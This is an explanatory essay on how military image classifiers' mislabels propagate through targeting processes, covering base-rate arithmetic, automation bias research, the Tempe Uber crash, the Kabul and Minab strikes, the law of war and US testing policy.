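When a classifier labels a bus as a tank, other software and several people normally handle the label before anyone fires at the bus, and they can correct the mistake or pass it on. They also face far more false detections than you would expect from the classifier's test accuracy.

### What happens to the label

Suppose a drone films a bus on a sandy road and the classifier labels it a tank with 84% confidence. The software draws a box around the bus on an analyst's screen and saves a record of the label, confidence, time and position. Other programs usually work from that record instead of the video, so somebody has to go back to the video to see the row of windows that shows the vehicle is a bus.

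A platform such as Maven Smart System then puts the record on a map with radar tracks, intercepted radio signals and older intelligence. If an analyst nominates the object as a target, American procedure is for staff to vet it, by checking whether the intelligence is accurate, and to validate it, by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Staff also compare the position with a list of protected sites, estimate the risk to civilians and choose a weapon. A commander, or an officer acting for the commander, decides whether to attack.

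Few of these steps can catch the wrong label. A military lawyer who accepts that the object is a tank will correctly conclude that the army may attack it. The list of protected sites covers schools and hospitals, so it won't flag a moving bus. The mistake will probably go uncorrected unless someone looks at the video again or finds other evidence about the vehicle.

Staff study a deliberate target in advance, sometimes for years, but may have only minutes to assess a dynamic target, such as a vehicle that has just appeared. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI mostly helps the US military with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed sites already on its lists. Classifiers therefore tend to matter most when people have little time to check their labels.

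### Why most detections of rare targets are wrong

Suppose drones film 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The classifier detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else:

true detections = 90% × 100 = 90

false detections = 1% × 99,900 = 999

share of detections that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8%

This classifier handles 99% of all objects correctly, yet 11 out of 12 detections are wrong. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

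share right = r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

Here r is the share of objects that are targets, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

| Targets among all objects | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True detections | False detections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 60% | 5% | 60 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
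| 100 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

The last row could describe the same classifier as the first, used on an armoured unit's base instead of a whole province. The share of correct detections depends as much on where an army uses the software as on how good it is. The second row shows how a moderate loss of accuracy in unfamiliar terrain can affect that share. Its 60% resembles a figure reported for Maven, but Maven's false alarm rate is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its detections are correct.

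Rarity also changes what a confidence score means. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of targets and other objects and is well calibrated on that mixture. A confidence of 84% then means odds of about 5.3 to 1 that an object is a target. If only one object in 1,000 is a target, the same evidence gives odds of about 5.3 to 999, or a probability of about 0.5%.

### Independent evidence and repeated evidence

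Other sources can improve these odds quickly. In the first row of the table, a detection is 90 times as likely for a target as for another object (90% against 1%), which raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999. Suppose that intercepted military radio traffic is 20 times as likely to come from near a tank as from near any other vehicle. Then

odds = (1/999) × 90 × 20 = 1.8

and the probability that the object is a tank rises from 8% to 64%.

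This multiplication works only if the sources err independently. If the second source is an analyst's note based on the same video frame, it adds nothing, and the correct figure is still 8%. Software that treats the note as new evidence will report 64% or more. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting. A language model that summarises detections could make the problem harder to notice, because a fluent paragraph about "a tank near the village" may leave out the fact that everything in it came from one detection.

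Critics of military AI worry about systems in which one algorithm's output becomes the next one's input. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project made with conflict specialists, presents militaries as handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. The arithmetic behind the worry is simple. If five programs work in sequence, each handles 95% of cases correctly and none corrects an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right in

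0.95⁵ = 77%

of cases. But the assumption that nothing gets corrected does most of the work here. A step that brings in new evidence, such as a second camera, can remove errors. A step that only sorts, ranks or summarises what it receives cannot remove them, and may hide how weak the original evidence was.

### Human review and automation bias

Having a person review each of the 1,089 detections can help a great deal. If the reviewer approves 95% of the true detections and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false detections remain, so 46% of the approved detections are correct. If the reviewer rejects only half of the false ones, 15% are correct.

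Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, those with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

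Experiments with military images had more mixed results. In *Target cueing in visual search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had military personnel search terrain for camouflaged targets while a display marked some of them. The marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. Participants trusted the computer aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased their reliance on the aid even when that reliance was unwarranted.

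Experience with AI seems to matter too. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how far a trained targeting officer would misjudge AI advice.

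Making a classifier more accurate can make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Someone reviewing a classifier's labels is in a similar position when 99 in a row have been correct and the next one marks a bus as a target.

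An officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites the remark as a sign that people's role in targeting is shrinking. The remark shows how fast the officer worked, but not how many of the detections were wrong. Nor does it show how closely the officer had looked at them, since an expert may need only a second to recognise a tank in a clear picture.

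The pace has increased since then. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to check each target, because many had been on lists for years and several teams can review targets at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to make sure a target is legitimate.

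Automation bias is older than trained classifiers. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the ship's combat system had marked the plane with a fighter jet's icon, and that the crew trusted the icon over contrary data, such as the plane's size. O'Connor points instead to investigations that blamed overwhelmed personnel. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since people under pressure have less time to question an icon.

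### How changing labels misled a car in Tempe

In the best-documented case of wrong software labels leading to a death, an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's labels in its 2019 report. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) and was roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected her.

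| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
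| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect new positions, it also considered how objects of that kind normally move. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, so it predicted that Herzberg would too. No predicted path entered the car's lane before the last 1.5 seconds, although she was walking steadily towards it.

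The software never used the label "pedestrian", because it could apply that label only near a crosswalk. People usually cross at crosswalks, but not always, so engineers had in effect built a spurious correlation into the design.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. It began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact. A human operator sat behind the wheel to catch such failures but had been looking at a phone. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

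Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Military engineers can take the same precaution, because a vehicle that the classifier labels a truck in one frame and a tank in the next is still one moving object. The changing label is also a reason to doubt the classification, and a system that reports only the latest label discards that information.

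### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the containers they took for explosives held water.

People made this mistake. Maven played no part in the strike, according to Kraus. Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, in which people interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. One Maven team member later argued that the ten people killed would have survived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

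No experiment can test that claim, and the details make it doubtful. A vehicle classifier would have correctly labelled the car a car, which would not have helped. The analysts were wrong about the driver's intentions and the contents of the containers, and target recognition software does not identify intentions. Software that detected people might have helped if it had drawn attention to the children near the car in time.

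### The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By October, Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including a foetus, down from an earlier official figure of 168. Reports from the first weeks gave higher tolls, such as the 175 in Crootof's article.

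An unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so the following account of the causes relies mostly on unnamed sources.

These sources largely agree that the military's information was out of date. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound before it became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. In July, The New Arab's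 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) added that, according to CNN's sources, officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

The school's wrong label as a military building came from an old database entry that was probably correct when someone wrote it. None of these reports attributes the label to an image classifier.

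The role of other software is less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. But *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven Smart System had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

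Both accounts can be true. People left the site on the list, the platform then moved it to the day's recommendations, and its appearance there may have looked like new confirmation. If so, this was automation bias without any error in image recognition.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the language model then used in Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the school's entry.

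Image analysis might even have prevented the strike. Satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Albergotti describes software that finds such changes by comparing old and new images. Staff normally submit a site for this comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone submitted this one. An internet search would also have revealed the school.

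The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want software to compare every target automatically with public sources such as Google Maps. False alarms matter much less in this role. Suppose five sites on a list of 1,000 are schools, and the software flags 90% of the schools and 5% of the other sites. It would flag about 54 sites, and only 8% of the flags would be right, the same share as in the first table. But here each false alarm takes an analyst some time to check, and on average four or five of the schools would get a second look.

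### Whether machines or institutions are the problem

Several Maven staff believe that machines would avoid mistakes that people make. One, who had witnessed a deadly friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" because it could have recognised patterns that people missed. The same person added that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Crootof supports part of this case by citing experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

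The second claim is too strong. Maven scored below human analysts in the tests reported in 2024, and a classifier can do far worse in unfamiliar terrain than it did in testing. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus replies that AI could save lives by spotting civilians quickly, but considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If the error rate halves while the number of strikes triples, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half.

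The International Committee of the Red Cross is more doubtful about machine learning. In a 2021 position paper, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to attack people. Trained classifiers make the first standard hard to meet, because nobody can read a network's learned rule from its weights. The proposed ban covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover software that draws boxes around possible targets on an analyst's screen, even if the analyst accepts nearly every box.

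Crootof argues that blaming the technology excuses the Pentagon too easily. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it scrapped these policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof made this argument in April, before most of the reporting on the database, and later evidence has mostly supported it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

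Crootof accepts that AI can speed up old kinds of error and add new ones, and that putting a person in the loop does not solve this by itself. Crootof and other critics therefore disagree mainly about what to fix first. A better classifier would not have corrected the Minab entry, and a classifier could still label buses as tanks even with a better database.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, rather than the decisions made by humans or machines. Without those checks, an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking would also give engineers the correct labels they need to measure a classifier's errors in use. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

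### Distinction and precaution

Two rules in the law of war apply directly to a wrong label. The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. A separate rule, proportionality, forbids attacks on real military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

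Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these duties most fully. If commanders are unsure whether an army is using a school, house or place of worship for military purposes, the treaty requires them to presume that it is not. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, although it accepts the basic duties as customary law. The Pentagon's manual, as revised in 2023, instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

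The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. A detection with an 8% chance of being right leaves doubt, but a commander who sees only "tank, 84%" may not know that the real chance is 8%. Which checks are feasible depends on the circumstances. It is hard to argue that nobody could have looked at a recent photograph of a building that has stood in the same place for years, but a launcher about to fire may leave time for only one more look.

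Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a crime. Crootof argues that if nobody acted wilfully, no individual is criminally liable, and victims have no assured route to compensation. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. International lawyers dispute how far recklessness, such as ignoring warnings about old intelligence, can count as intent.

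### What US policy requires of testing

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a system in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, then test it again after significant changes, which should include retraining a classifier. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

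Crootof recounts a DARPA test that illustrates why testing against an adapting enemy is required. Eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Their tricks included somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box and imitating a fir tree.

It is less clear whether the directive covers a platform like Maven Smart System. That determines which tests the Pentagon has to run. The directive applies to weapon systems, including those that find and suggest targets for an operator, but a planning platform that serves many weapons may count as ordinary software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons to use against them. According to Kraus, Gen. Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system.

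Recent policy has put more weight on speed. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

The directive sets no minimum accuracy or maximum false alarm rate, and it does not say how rare targets should be in a test. Their rarity can greatly change the share of detections that are right. On a range with 50 tanks and 50 other vehicles, the classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 45 true detections and, on average, half a false one. A tester could truthfully report that 99% of its detections were right. Among 100,000 objects with 100 targets, 8% of the same classifier's detections would be right.
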